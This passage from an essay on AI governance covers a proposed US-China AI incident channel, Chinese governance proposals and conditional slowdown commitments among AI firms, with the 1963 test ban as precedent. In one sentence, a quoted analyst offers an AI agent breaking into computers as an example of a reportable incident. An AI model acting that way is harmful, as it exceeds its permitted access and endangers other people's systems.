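The US-China incident channel is more practical. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could trigger a report. Kyle Chan expected the governments to concentrate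 on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

The United States has no national law of that kind, partly because opponents of AI regulation say it would help China. The race argument can therefore hinder an agreement meant to make the race less dangerous. A communication channel can also go unused when it is most needed. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

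China has made broader proposals. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for risk-based testing, human control, and an equal right for every country to develop AI. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Supporters can cite these as evidence that China is willing to negotiate. But the 2023 initiative also opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, a description that largely fits American chip controls. China wants an agreement to reduce such barriers, while Amodei wants to strengthen them so that democracies are in a position to make one.

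### What one party can start alone

A company can admit evaluators, sign a Windfall Clause or delay a release without waiting for anyone. A government can fund defensive tools, strengthen liability and require incident reports. These steps cause delays of days or weeks, or mainly cost money, so a leader that is seven months ahead can take them even if nobody follows. But a limit that slowed research for a year or more would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too.

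A country can try to get its rivals to hold back by making a conditional commitment, which binds it only as long as they do the same. On 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Less than two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. His promise was not the only cause, since negotiations had been going on for years. Holding back was also fairly easy, because both superpowers had recently finished large series of tests and could continue testing underground. Rivals could also detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, unlike a secret AI training run.

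Companies could make similar promises. Anthropic, for example, could offer to hold back its next model for two extra months if OpenAI and Google did the same and embedded evaluators confirmed it. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) found in a race model that such agreements can work well if companies are free to stay out but face penalties if they join and then cheat. The promises of September 2026 had no such penalties, so OpenAI could offer its assessors less than Altman had pledged and lose only some goodwill.

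The conditions attached to a promise to slow down also need care. The Paris climate agreement took effect once 55 countries that produced 55 per cent of emissions had joined, so no single country could block it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests required 44 named states to ratify it, and it has never entered into force. A promise to slow down only if every AI developer in the world does the same would probably never take effect either. One that required only the three or four companies closest to the frontier to slow down would leave some rivals free to catch up, but it could begin much sooner.
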